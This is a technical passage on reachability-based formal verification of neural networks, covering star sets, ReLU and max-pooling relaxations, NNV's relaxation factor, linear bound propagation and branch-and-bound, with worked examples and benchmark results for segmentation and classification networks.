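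| Generator | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Range from the star set | [1, 3] | [1, 5] | [5, 5] | [5, 9] | [3, 5] |
| Range from intervals | [1, 3] | [1, 5] | [3, 7] | [5, 9] | [3, 5] |

One can check the result at α = 1, where the input is (2, 2) and the layer produces (3, 5, 5, 5, 3), which equals the anchor plus the generator. If a programmer mistakenly added the bias to the generator as well, the star set would instead give (4, 6, 6, 6, 4).

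The middle output is always 5, because the increase in one input cancels the decrease in the other. Interval arithmetic treats the two inputs as independent, with ranges [0, 2] and [2, 4], so it returns [3, 7].

Stuart and Duggirala use a definition in which the stride equals the filter size. Each voxel then expands into its own block and the blocks never overlap, as in the 2 × 2 upsampling step of many U-Nets. Contributions from different input channels are still summed, so they can still cancel.

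Some decoders enlarge arrays by copying values or by interpolating between neighbours. Both operations are linear with fixed weights, so the same rule applies. Max-unpooling, which puts values back where an earlier max-pooling layer found its maxima, is not linear, because those positions can change from image to image. VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists all these layers as supported by NNV. It also lists transposed convolution in one and two dimensions, but not in three. NNV can therefore represent a set of kidney scans, but it would need a new layer to handle a decoder like the one in the kidney network.

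### Skip connections

Attaching an encoder array to a decoder array is trivial for a single image, but with star sets the verifier must determine how the weights in the encoder's set relate to those in the decoder's.

Both sets describe features of the same input images, but they usually have different numbers of generators. The saved encoder set has k generators. The decoder set started from the same k variables, but the usual approximation adds a variable for each unstable ReLU in the layers that follow, so the decoder set has n generators, with n ≥ k. In one of the kidney tests, the set grew from one generator at the input to 821 at the output.

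Stuart and Duggirala give two rules for joining the sets. Let the encoder set have anchor a, generators g₁, …, gₖ and constraints P₁, and let the decoder set have anchor a′, generators g′₁, …, g′ₙ and constraints P₂. A pair such as (a, a′) denotes the concatenation of the two arrays.

**Keeping the shared variables.** The verifier joins the generators that belong to the same variable, and pads with zeros where the encoder has no generator:

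- anchor: (a, a′)
- generators: (g₁, g′₁), …, (gₖ, g′ₖ), (0, g′ₖ₊₁), …, (0, g′ₙ)
- constraints: P₂

The result has n generators. P₂ is sufficient because the layers in between only add constraints, so it already includes every constraint in P₁. This rule is sound because, for every image in the input set, a single choice of weights reproduces both the encoder array and the decoder array. Joining the sets this way adds no approximation error.

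**Renaming the variables.** The verifier gives the encoder set new variables, with a copy of its old constraints:

- anchor: (a, a′)
- generators: (g₁, 0), …, (gₖ, 0), (0, g′₁), …, (0, g′ₙ)
- constraints: P₁ on the new variables, and P₂ on the old ones

The result has k + n generators. It is sound, because giving the new variables the same values as the old ones recovers every true pair of arrays. But it also contains pairs in which the encoder half comes from one image and the decoder half from another.

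An example with one variable shows how renaming loses precision. Suppose that at some pixel the encoder value is α and the decoder value is 1 + α, with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, and that the next convolution subtracts the encoder value from the decoder value. With the shared variable, the result is (1 + α) − α = 1 for every image. Renaming the encoder's variable to γ, with −1 ≤ γ ≤ 1, gives 1 + α − γ, which ranges from −1 to 3.

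If a ReLU comes next, the loss of precision grows. The value 1 passes through unchanged, but the range from −1 to 3 includes zero, so the ReLU counts as unstable and the verifier has to approximate it with another variable. If the convolution had added the two values instead, both rules would have given the range −1 to 3. In general, if α contributes pα through the encoder half and rα through the decoder half, its combined effect is at most |p + r| with a shared variable and |p| + |r| after renaming. These bounds are equal when p and r have the same sign. Trained filters contain weights of both signs, so some cancellation is likely at every skip connection.

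Renaming also breaks links between variables that exist only in the constraints. Stuart and Duggirala consider a voxel with value −1 + α, where −2 ≤ α ≤ 2, so its range is −3 to 1. Their ReLU approximation replaces the voxel's output with a new variable β, subject to β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α and β ≤ (α + 2)/4. Joining the arrays from before and after the ReLU gives two generators under the shared rule and three after renaming. If the next layer subtracts the value before the ReLU from the value after it, the shared rule bounds the difference β − (−1 + α) between 0 and 3, which is its true range. After renaming, the bounds widen to −1 and 4.

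Despite these losses, Stuart and Duggirala sometimes prefer to rename the variables because it is faster. In the voxel example, the generator for α is zero everywhere after the ReLU, because β has replaced α in the only value that α affected, and α now appears only in the constraints. When many generators become zero in this way, the verifier wastes time convolving arrays of zeros, so Stuart and Duggirala drop those arrays and rename the variables. Dropping arrays also disrupts the numbering that the shared rule depends on, since the fifth array on one side may no longer belong to the same variable as the fifth on the other.

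Instead of renaming, a tool could drop the empty arrays and keep a list of which variable each remaining array belongs to. That would save the same multiplications without losing the correlation, but would require more bookkeeping. Stuart and Duggirala leave the choice between their two rules to the user. Since both are sound, a user could start with the faster one and switch to the shared rule if too many voxels remain undecided.

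Some networks add the encoder array to the decoder array instead of concatenating them. If the two arrays share variables, the verifier adds their anchors and, for each variable, adds their generators. Renaming the variables in one array loses precision immediately here, because the addition mixes the two arrays.

### Zonotopes and intervals at the same layers

A zonotope also has an anchor and generators, but each of its weights ranges from −1 to 1 independently of the others. *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) describes a zonotope as an affine image of a hypercube and a star set as an affine image of a polytope, which can be any shape defined by linear constraints.

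The proof that affine layers are exact doesn't depend on the form of the constraints, so it also holds for zonotopes. If a zonotope and a star set start from the same input box, they represent the same set after any number of convolutions, average poolings and normalisations. They also handle skip connections the same way, because the two branches can share a zonotope's weights. Star sets are more precise than zonotopes only when constraints link the weights, either in the input set or after a ReLU.

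Intervals lose precision even at linear layers because they ignore dependencies between values. For an L∞ ball, the ranges are still exact after the first convolution, because every pixel varies independently, but they may not be after the second. At a skip connection, interval analysis has no shared variables to track the correlation between the two branches, so it always loses the correlation that other representations lose when their variables are renamed.

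| | Intervals | Zonotope | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weights | no weights | each between −1 and 1 | any linear constraints |
| Affine layer | over-approximation in general | exact | exact |
| Skip connection | correlation lost | correlation kept if variables are shared | correlation kept if variables are shared |
| Adding a linear condition on the values | approximate in general | approximate in general | exact, with one more constraint |
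| Range of one value | already stored | anchor ± sum of absolute generator values | two linear programs |

Star sets are more precise than zonotopes, but they need more computation to find the range of a value, for example to check whether a ReLU is unstable. A zonotope needs only one sum, while a star set requires solving two optimisation problems, one for each end of the range. Tran and colleagues estimate that at 0.01 seconds per problem, finding the ranges of all values in a 224 × 224 × 32 array would take about ten hours. A faster method uses only the range of each weight and ignores the constraints that link the weights, which amounts to treating the star set as a zonotope. The resulting ranges are sound but may be wider than necessary. They are exact as long as the constraints still describe a box, as they do for an L∞ ball before the first ReLU.

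Bak and colleagues propose two intermediate representations, octatopes and hexatopes. Octatopes allow constraints on at most two weights at a time, of the form ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ d, while hexatopes allow only differences, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ d. Both remain exact under affine layers, and finding a range reduces to a network-flow problem, which has faster algorithms than general linear programming. They tested the idea on the small ACAS Xu networks.

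## Approximating ReLU and max-pooling, and setting the relaxation factor

The effect of a ReLU on a star set depends on the range of each value. If a value is never negative over the set, the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If it is never positive, the verifier writes a zero at that position in the anchor and in every generator. The result is exact in both cases. The difficult units are the unstable ones, whose values can be either negative or positive over the set.

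### Splitting the set

The exact method splits the set at zero. The voxel from the previous section, x = −1 + α with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2, ranges from −3 to 1 and changes sign at α = 1, so the verifier makes two star sets. One adds the constraint α ≥ 1 and keeps the value −1 + α, and the other adds α ≤ 1 and sets the value to 0. Together they contain exactly the outputs the ReLU can produce.

Each further unstable unit can double the number of sets, so ten units give up to 1,024 and thirty more than a billion.

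Many of these sets may be empty. Suppose a second unit in the same layer has the input 1 + α, which changes sign at α = −1. There are four combinations of signs, but no α makes the first input positive and the second negative, so only three sets remain. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* recommends finding empty sets early with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. An input set with one free variable is a line segment, which n units in the first ReLU layer can cut into at most n + 1 pieces. Later layers can cut each piece again, but the exact method is still much more likely to finish on a brightness or darkening set than on an L∞ ball.

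In their ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues ran the exact method on VGG16 and VGG19 with input sets of this kind, in which the only variable was the strength of a known attack on a photograph of a bell pepper. For VGG16, exact analysis took about 64 seconds and approximate analysis about 60. Running times for VGG19 were less predictable, and in the worst case the exact method took 1,770 seconds and the approximate method 197. At 98% of the attack's full strength, the exact method showed that VGG19 was not robust and produced an image that the network labels as a strawberry, while the approximate method returned "unknown".

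### Keeping one set

The approximate method never splits. It replaces the output of each unstable ReLU with a new predicate variable β and adds three constraints. For an input x with range [l, u], where l < 0 < u, they are

β ≥ 0

β ≥ x

β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

For the range [−3, 1], the upper constraint is β ≤ (x + 3)/4. It matches the ReLU at both ends, giving 0 at x = −3 and 1 at x = 1, but is too loose in between. At x = 0, for example, the ReLU outputs 0, but β can be as large as 3/4. On a plot of β against x, the true ReLU is a bent line, while the constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The triangle's area is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, or −l·u/2 for a general range [l, u] with l < 0 < u.

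To update the star set, the verifier sets the unit's entry to zero in the anchor and all the old generators, then adds one generator with a 1 in that entry and zeros elsewhere. A layer with n unstable units adds n variables and 3n constraints, and the output is still a single star set.

A zonotope can't store these constraints, because its weights have to vary independently. The usual zonotope approximation puts the output between two parallel lines, here x/4 and (x + 3)/4. The area between them is 3, which is twice the area of the triangle, and this ratio holds for any l and u. The region between the lines also includes negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. Tran and colleagues could not use zonotopes to prove any of three digit classifiers robust to a darkening attack, although the approximate star method succeeded on most images. In one case the zonotope analysis introduced so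 many new variables that it took 93 seconds, while the star analysis took 0.74. VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods* nevertheless lists zonotopes as the fast option, since they need no linear programs.

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the whole bent line, so it is the tightest possible convex relaxation of a ReLU with one input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) starts from this triangle and derives tighter constraints by considering all the values that enter the weighted sum before the ReLU. Without such constraints, more computing time helps only up to a point. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve triangle relaxations to optimality for digit and photo classifiers. This hardly narrowed the gap between the robustness that verifiers could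 prove and the robustness that an attack had failed to disprove. The approximate star method at its most precise setting solves essentially the same problem, so some pixels that it leaves unknown may well be robust.

### Where the linear programs come from

The verifier needs l and u to check whether a unit is unstable and, if it is, to construct the triangle. Finding their exact values takes two linear programs, one minimising and one maximising the unit's input subject to Pα ≤ q.

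The cheap estimate ignores the constraints that link the variables, so it can be too wide. Take

x = −1 + 2α₁ + α₂

with both variables between −1 and 1, and with the additional constraint −1 ≤ α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. Ignoring the additional constraint gives −1 ± 3, so the estimated range is [−4, 2]. The linear programs respect it. The largest value they find is 1, at α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and the smallest is −3, at α₁ = −1 and α₂ = 0. The true range is [−3, 1].

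With the estimated range, the upper constraint on β becomes β ≤ (x + 4)/3, and the area of the triangle grows from 1.5 to 4 × 2/2 = 4. The star set's other constraints still keep x between −3 and 1, which cuts off two corners of the triangle and leaves an area of 3.5. At x = 1, the output can now be as high as 5/3, although the true value is 1.

| | Bounds from linear programs | Bounds from the cheap estimate |
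|---|---|---|
| Range used | [−3, 1] | [−4, 2] |
| Upper constraint | β ≤ (x + 3)/4 | β ≤ (x + 4)/3 |
| Area of the triangle | 1.5 | 4 |
| Largest β at x = 0 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Largest β at x = 1 | 1 | 1.67 |

Approximation error carries forward because a wider output range at one layer widens the ranges at the next. More units there then appear unstable, and each one adds a variable and another triangle relaxation.

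NNV first computes the estimate for every unit, then solves linear programs only where the estimated range contains zero. *NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) calls this step zonotope pre-filtering. It avoids most of the linear programs, but a segmentation network has so many units that many programs remain. Suppose a layer outputs 32 channels of 64 × 84 values, or 172,032 values, and the estimate leaves 1% undecided. The layer then needs about 3,440 linear programs, two for each of about 1,720 units. The programs also get larger with depth, because each earlier unstable unit adds one variable and three constraints.

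### Relaxed reachability, step by step

In their 2021 segmentation study, Tran and colleagues introduced a way to skip part of this work, called relaxed reachability. The user chooses a *relaxation factor* between 0 and 1, the share of undecided units for which the verifier solves no linear programs. At each ReLU layer, the verifier goes through these steps:

1. Estimate a lower and an upper bound for every unit from the ranges of the predicate variables.
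2. Settle the units whose estimated range shows them to be stable.
3. Rank the undecided units.
4. Solve two linear programs for each unit at the top of the ranking. If the tighter range turns out not to cross zero, the unit is stable and needs no new variable.
5. Keep the estimated bounds for the units further down.
6. Add a variable and three constraints for each unit that may still be unstable.

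With 1,000 undecided units and a relaxation factor of 0.8, the verifier solves 400 linear programs instead of 2,000. A factor of 0 gives the ordinary approximate method. With a factor of 1, the verifier computes the bounds without linear programs.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list four ranking rules: random, range, area and bound. They give no formulas, but the names suggest that the first rule picks units at random. The range rule would rank units with the widest estimated range, u − l, first, and the area rule would do the same for those with the largest triangle, −l·u/2. The bound rule would rank units by the size of the bounds themselves.

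These rules can select different units. Suppose one unit has the estimated range [−9, 0.5] and another has [−3, 3]. The range rule selects the first because its range is wider (9.5 versus 6), while the area rule selects the second because its triangle has a larger area (4.5 versus 2.25).

Area is the more direct measure of the error a unit adds, although it does not account for the next layer's weights. The area rule also gives low priority to many units that are nearly stable, because a bound close to zero makes the triangle small. Yet a linear program for the first unit, for example, might lower its upper bound from 0.5 to below zero, which would make the unit stable and save a variable in every later layer.

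### Why every factor is sound

Relaxation changes how tight the bounds are, but the proof holds for any bounds that contain the true range. The quick estimate's bounds always contain it, because ignoring constraints can only add to the combinations of values the variables can take.

For any image in the input set, let x be the value it produces at an unstable unit, and let β be the true output, the larger of 0 and x. Then β ≥ 0 and β ≥ x. The upper constraint also holds, because the ReLU curve bends upwards and so never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends. The true output is therefore in the star set. The same argument applies at each following layer, so the final set contains the network's output for every image in the input set. A small disadvantage of linear programs is that a solver's answer is correct only up to a numerical tolerance, which a strict proof would have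 to take into account.

Verdicts from different runs on the same input set can therefore be combined. If one run proves a pixel robust at a factor of 0.9 and another run, using a different ranking rule, proves a second pixel robust, both proofs hold. The reachable set at factor 0 lies inside the set at any other factor, since tighter bounds always lower the upper constraint. Sets at two intermediate factors are not guaranteed to nest this way, because the ranking in deeper layers can change from run to run.

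### Max-pooling

Average pooling is linear, so the verifier can apply it without computing the ranges of pixel values. For max-pooling, it has to determine which pixels in each window can have the largest value.

The 2 × 2 window from the previous section contains 0, 4 + α, 2 and 3, with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. The largest pixel is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 when α ≤ −1, so the exact method splits the set at α = −1. In the worst case, any of the four pixels in every window could be the largest. A 64 × 84 array has 1,344 such windows per channel, so the number of sets could reach 4¹³⁴⁴, which is the square of the worst case of 2¹³⁴⁴ for a ReLU layer with 1,344 units.

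The approximate method again adds one variable per undecided window. Tran and colleagues use the constraints

β ≥ 4 + α

β ≥ 3

β ≤ 6

where 6 is the highest value that any pixel in the window can take. This upper constraint is flat. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but β can still be 6. Plotted against α, the constraints enclose an area of 7.5.

A sloping constraint would give a much tighter approximation. The maximum of 3 and 4 + α equals 3 + ReLU(1 + α), and the input 1 + α ranges from −1 to 3. The triangle for this ReLU gives β ≤ 3 + 3(α + 2)/4 and an area of 1.5, a fifth of the other area, with the same number of variables and constraints. For windows with more than two candidates, one could take the maximum of two pixels at a time, though this would add variables.

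Finding the candidates also takes longer than finding unstable ReLUs, because max-pooling compares the values in a window with one another instead of comparing one value with zero. The verifier first uses estimated ranges to discard every pixel that is always below some other pixel, then solves linear programs for the rest. When Tran and colleagues timed each layer in an analysis of VGG19, the 5 max-pooling and 18 ReLU layers took most of the time, and the convolutions took little.

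A higher relaxation factor may not help with max-pooling. VeriVITAL's *Adding New Reachability Methods* defines the factor as a share of the undecided ReLU units and does not mention pooling windows. Someone free to change the network can replace max-pooling with average pooling, an option tested in the later experiments on digit images.

### Collecting each pixel's possible classes

Given a set of images, the pixel-classification layer at the end of a segmentation network must return every class that a pixel might receive. Choosing a label is much like max-pooling over the classes, except that it returns the position of the maximum rather than its value.

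The verifier therefore uses the same filter, a version of the interval check described earlier that keeps each class whose upper bound reaches the highest lower bound. Suppose a pixel in a street scene has these ranges:

| Class | Logit range | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Road | [2.1, 3.0] | yes |
| Pavement | [1.8, 2.4] | yes |
| Car | [0.3, 1.9] | no |

The highest lower bound is 2.1. The score for car can never reach it, so the pixel's possible classes are road and pavement, and its verdict is unknown.

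An image of 64 × 84 pixels with 11 classes has 59,136 logits, and finding their exact ranges would take 118,272 linear programs. It therefore makes sense to start from estimated ranges, even after running the ReLU layers at factor 0. The filter then shows where a linear program could still change a verdict. For the pixel above, one program that minimises the road logit minus the pavement logit is enough. If the minimum is positive, the pixel is always labelled road. If 160 pixels each have one rival class left, 160 programs will resolve every pixel that this star set can resolve. VeriVITAL describes the general test, which checks whether the reachable set intersects the region where the property fails.

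### What relaxation costs in practice

In their paper on NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues compare the exact method, the approximate method and 50% relaxation with the range rule. Property 3 of ACAS Xu concerns encounters where another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. The RL benchmark consists of controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Method | Verified | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
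|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu property 3 (20 instances) | exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 s |
| | approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| | 50% relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 s |
| RL (50 instances) | exact | 32 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 5.36 s |
| | approximate | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 s |
| | 50% relaxed | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 s |

On property 3, relaxation saved 0.39 seconds per instance but lost nine of the ten proofs. On the RL networks, it cut the time by more than 40% without losing any proofs. The approximate method also verified more instances of property 3 than the exact method, which reached the 900-second limit nine times. The exact method's mean time must exclude those runs, since they alone would bring the average over 20 instances to 405 seconds.

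These are small control networks, so their results may not carry over to images, but they do show that the same factor can be harmless for one network and very harmful for another. Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) provide a sharper contrast in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*. Their tests include verifying a network that sorts enzymes, represented as graphs, into six classes. The table compares their results for a perturbation radius of 0.005, on features scaled to between −1 and 1, with an earlier test of ACAS Xu property 3 by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues.

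| Programs skipped | ACAS Xu: proved, of 45 | ACAS Xu: time | Enzymes: proved, of 81 | Enzymes: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 0.64 s | 45 | 8.00 s |
| 25% | 8 | 0.62 s | – | – |
| 50% | 2 | 0.57 s | 44 | 4.19 s |
| 75% | 1 | 0.38 s | – | – |
| 80% | – | – | 44 | 1.79 s |
| 90% | – | – | 44 | 0.99 s |
| 100% | 0 | 0.03 s | – | – |

For the enzymes, the time falls almost in proportion to the number of linear programs, and a factor of 0.9 loses one proof out of 45. For ACAS Xu, skipping a quarter of the programs loses 21 of 29 proofs and saves 3% of the time. Linear programs take most of the time there too, since the run without any takes only 0.03 seconds. The saving is probably small because loose bounds in the early layers leave more units undecided in the later ones, so the verifier skips some programs but creates others.

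Depth probably accounts for part of the difference. The ACAS Xu networks have six ReLU layers in which errors can build up, and the enzyme network has about half as many. The enzyme network's input sets are also small balls around known examples, while property 3 covers a whole region of flight situations. But the size of the input set also matters for the enzymes. At a radius of 0.01, a factor of 0.9 yields only six of the nine proofs that factor 0 yields. At 0.02, no setting yields a proof, and factor 0 takes 98 seconds per graph, compared with 12 seconds at 0.9.

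The only image test of relaxation in NNV3 used a small residual network that classifies handwritten digits. With 50% relaxation and the area rule, Tumlin and colleagues verified all 25 test images at every radius up to 8/255 of the pixel range. The total time for the 25 images rose from 6 seconds at 1/255 to 35 seconds at 8/255. A competing tool that propagates linear bounds without linear programs, the approach described in the next section, also verified every image. The task was therefore too easy to show how much precision relaxation loses.

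### Choosing the factor

NNV's default relaxation factor is 0, and its segmentation tutorial uses 0.5 for 64 × 84 digit images. Neither value is right in general, so it is better to choose the factor from a few trial runs on representative images.

It makes sense to sample the input set for counterexamples first, as VeriVITAL suggests. If a relaxed run leaves undecided only pixels whose labels change in a sampled image, a more precise run would be unnecessary.

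A factor of about 0.9 is a reasonable first trial. If that run proves nearly all the pixels robust, the user can stop there. If many remain unknown, the user might try 0.5 next and compare the two runs to see whether the network behaves more like the enzyme classifier or ACAS Xu. If the time rises steeply but few more pixels are proved robust, the high factor was a good choice. If the time hardly changes, relaxation is losing proofs without saving much time, and the user should go straight to 0. Pixels proved robust in earlier runs stay proved.

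For an L∞ ball, the estimated bounds are exact at the first ReLU layer, so skipping linear programs there loses no precision. It would therefore be best to use a factor of 1 at that layer and a lower one afterwards. VeriVITAL's *reachOptions Reference* lists the factor as a single number for the whole analysis, so a user would have to run the layers separately or change the code to vary it.

A faster solver and parallel computation can both save time without changing the bounds, so they are worth trying before raising the relaxation factor. According to VeriVITAL's *LP Solvers & Configuration*, the free solver GLPK is faster than MATLAB's `linprog`, which is NNV's default, and the commercial solver Gurobi is faster still. The linear programs within a layer are independent of one another, so several processor cores can solve them in parallel.

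Raising the factor doesn't help a run that fails for lack of memory, and it can increase memory use. The verifier stores a full-size generator for every unit it cannot prove stable, and looser bounds leave more such units. If memory is the limit, a lower factor may allow the analysis to finish, provided there is time to solve the programs.

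## Using bound propagation and branch-and-bound instead of star sets

Star-set methods propagate a description of the whole input set forwards through the network. Linear bound propagation works backwards from one output quantity, such as the difference between the logits of the expected class and a rival class at one pixel. The verifier replaces this quantity with a linear lower bound and rewrites the bound layer by layer until it depends only on the input pixels. If the minimum of the final bound over the input set is positive, the expected class has a higher logit than the rival for every image in the set.

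Two groups developed the method at about the same time, one calling it CROWN and the other DeepPoly. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, according to a tool description reproduced in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix et al., 2022).

### Two lines for each ReLU

For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the verifier bounds the output a by two lines:

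λz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

The upper line is the same one star sets use. The lower line, λz, replaces the two constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. It is sound for any slope λ between 0 and 1, because the ReLU outputs z when z is positive, which is at least λz, and 0 when z is negative, where λz is at most 0.

A single lower line is less precise than two constraints. For a range of −3 to 1, the triangle in a star set has an area of 1.5, while the region between the two lines has an area of 2 with λ = 0 and 6 with λ = 1. Simple versions of the method pick whichever of these two slopes gives the smaller area. The single line lets the verifier avoid solving linear programs, because substituting it into a linear expression gives another linear expression.

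### A two-unit example

Suppose two input values, x₁ and x₂, each vary between −1 and 1, and the network has two ReLU units:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, a₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂, a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

Let d = 2 + a₁ − a₂ be the expected class's logit minus its rival's. The label is safe if d is always positive.

1. **Bound the units.** Both z₁ and z₂ range from −3 to 3, so both ReLUs are unstable.
2. **Choose the lines.** A lower bound on d needs a lower bound on a₁, which has a plus sign, and an upper bound on a₂, which has a minus sign. This gives d ≥ 2 + λz₁ − (z₂ + 3)/2.
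3. **Substitute the inputs.** Replacing z₁ and z₂ by their definitions gives d ≥ 0.5 + (2λ − 0.5)x₁ + (λ − 1)x₂.
4. **Read off the minimum.** Each input takes whichever end of its range lowers the sum, so d ≥ 0.5 − |2λ − 0.5| − |λ − 1|.

| Method | Lower bound on d |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 |
| Two lines, λ = 0 or λ = 1 | −1 |
| Two lines, λ = 1/4 | −0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.5 |

Here, a slope of 1/4 gives the best bound, while a slope of 0 or 1 does no better than intervals. In a real network, α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them a little at a time in the direction that raises the bound. It can stop the search at any point because every slope gives a valid bound.

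A star set also gives −0.25 in this example if a linear program minimises d. For given ranges of the hidden units, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than that linear program, because the triangle always lies between the two lines. But α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes used to compute those ranges, which can make the triangles smaller.

If the final expression is c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, its minimum over an L∞ ball of radius ε around an image x₀ is c + Σ wᵢx₀ᵢ − ε Σ |wᵢ|. For a brightness set, the verifier first substitutes x = x₀ + α, then minimises over the single variable α.

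### Passing backwards through a U-Net

The verifier stores the current expression as a constant and an array of coefficients, one for each value in the current layer. We call this array a *backward row*.

When the verifier goes backwards through a convolution, it multiplies each output's coefficient by the filter weights to get coefficients for the inputs in that output's window, and adds these where windows overlap. This operation is a transposed convolution, and the backward step through a transposed convolution is an ordinary convolution.

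The earlier transposed convolution had the filter (1, 2, 1), a stride of 2, a bias of 1, two inputs and five outputs. Suppose the quantity to bound is the third output minus the fourth, so the row is (0, 0, 1, −1, 0). The input x₁ affects outputs 1 to 3, so its coefficient is 1·0 + 2·0 + 1·1 = 1. The input x₂ affects outputs 3 to 5, so its coefficient is 1·1 + 2·(−1) + 1·0 = −1. The biases cancel, leaving x₁ − x₂. For the inputs (1, 3), this gives −2, which matches the difference between the third output, 5, and the fourth, 7.

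At a skip connection that concatenates arrays, the verifier splits the row of coefficients in two. It passes the coefficients of the copied encoder channels directly back to the encoder layer that produced them. It propagates the others back through the decoder and the deeper part of the encoder to the same layer, where it adds the two rows. If the skip connection adds the arrays instead, the verifier sends a copy of the full row along both branches.

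In the earlier skip-connection example, the encoder value was α, the decoder value was 1 + α, and the next layer subtracted the first from the second. Backward propagation adds −α from the skip branch to 1 + α from the decoder branch and gets exactly 1. This matches the result of the star-set rule that keeps the shared variables, and the verifier doesn't have to match generators. If the decoder branch contains unstable ReLUs, the lines that bound them change the coefficients, and the terms cancel only partially.

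Average pooling and batch normalisation are simple to handle because the verifier only has to distribute or rescale coefficients. Max-pooling needs its own linear bounds or a conversion to ReLUs. Müller and colleagues report that the developer of nnenum, a verifier based on star sets, used such a conversion to make VGG16 analysable.

### Why the cost multiplies in segmentation

Each comparison between two logits needs a row of its own, which makes 53,760 rows for a 64 × 84 image with 11 classes.

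The hidden layers usually need even more. In the two-unit example, the ranges of z₁ and z₂ came directly from the inputs. Deeper in a network, the verifier must run the same backward procedure from each unit to find its range before it can draw the unit's two lines. For the layer of 172,032 units in the previous section, this takes 344,064 rows, one for each lower bound and one for each upper bound. Rows from the tenth layer must pass back through nine others, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the depth.

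This is more manageable because the rows are independent and, in a convolutional network, start out with mostly zero entries. A graphics processor can handle many rows at once, as far as its memory allows. A row that starts at one unit and goes back through three 3 × 3 convolutions covers only 7 × 7 positions, and a verifier can skip the zeros around them. This saves less computation in the deep layers of a U-Net, where pooling quickly widens the area a row covers until it may include most of the image.

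### Cheap bounds first

A verifier can avoid many of these rows by first computing intervals, which takes a single forward pass. A unit needs no lines if its interval shows that it is stable, because the backward pass either keeps its coefficient unchanged or sets it to zero. If the intervals leave 1% of the units in the same layer undecided, the layer needs about 3,440 rows instead of 344,064.

Interval bounds become looser with depth, so they determine the sign of fewer units' inputs in later layers. For the remaining units, a verifier can compute backward bounds with fixed slopes, then search for better slopes only where the range between those bounds still contains zero. Every stage is sound, so the verifier can keep the tightest lower and upper bounds found for each unit.

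Some tools apply the same idea to whole properties. Debona, which entered the 2022 competition, first tries a less computationally demanding method with each unit's two lines parallel, and allows independent lines only if that fails. NeVer2, described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), uses linear bounds to separate stable from unstable units and star sets to express the problem, but it supports only plain feed-forward ReLU networks.

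A baseline tool called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much the stages that need little compute can achieve. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN with fixed slopes, then optimises the slopes and stops. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The simple methods found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which probably explains part of the difference.

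### Splitting when the bounds do not decide

In the two-unit example, the best bound was −0.25, although the true minimum is 0.5. *Branch-and-bound* closes such gaps by splitting the problem at an unstable unit and bounding each part separately. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls it the state-of-the-art approach to verification.

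Take a split at z₂:

- If z₂ ≤ 0, then a₂ = 0, so d = 2 + a₁, which is at least 2.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, then a₂ = z₂ exactly, so d ≥ 2 + λz₁ − z₂ = 2 + (2λ − 1)x₁ + (λ − 2)x₂. With λ = 1/2, the minimum is 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5.

Both bounds are positive, which proves the label. Bounding the second case did not require imposing the condition z₂ ≥ 0 itself, but doing so helps in harder problems. α,β-CROWN includes this condition by subtracting βz₂ from d, where β ≥ 0. Wherever z₂ ≥ 0, d − βz₂ is at most d, so a lower bound on d − βz₂ is also a lower bound on d. The verifier searches for the β that gives the highest bound.

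If a part remains undecided, the verifier splits it again at another unit. The exact star method also splits at zero, but branch-and-bound splits only where the bounds are too loose to decide the property. In the worst case, it still has to consider every combination of signs. The order in which it explores the parts can matter when a counterexample exists, because finding one ends the search, whereas a proof requires settling every part.

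A benchmark of large image classifiers in the 2022 competition shows how much these refinements can add. Its proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify or whose classification an attack could change, which left 98 instances at a radius of 1/255. Müller and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 69 of them, with time limits of 200 to 300 seconds.

But running times are hard to predict. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers in which 2,994 of 60,000 problems (about 5%) were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. If the same fraction of pixels in a 64 × 84 image reached that limit, those pixels, about 268 in all, would take more than three days to process one at a time.

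A verifier can split the input set instead of the units, as PyRAT does for small networks. Input splitting suits brightness and darkening sets because each has a single variable, whose range the verifier can cut into short pieces. For an L∞ ball with 5,376 independent pixels, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2⁵³⁷⁶ parts.

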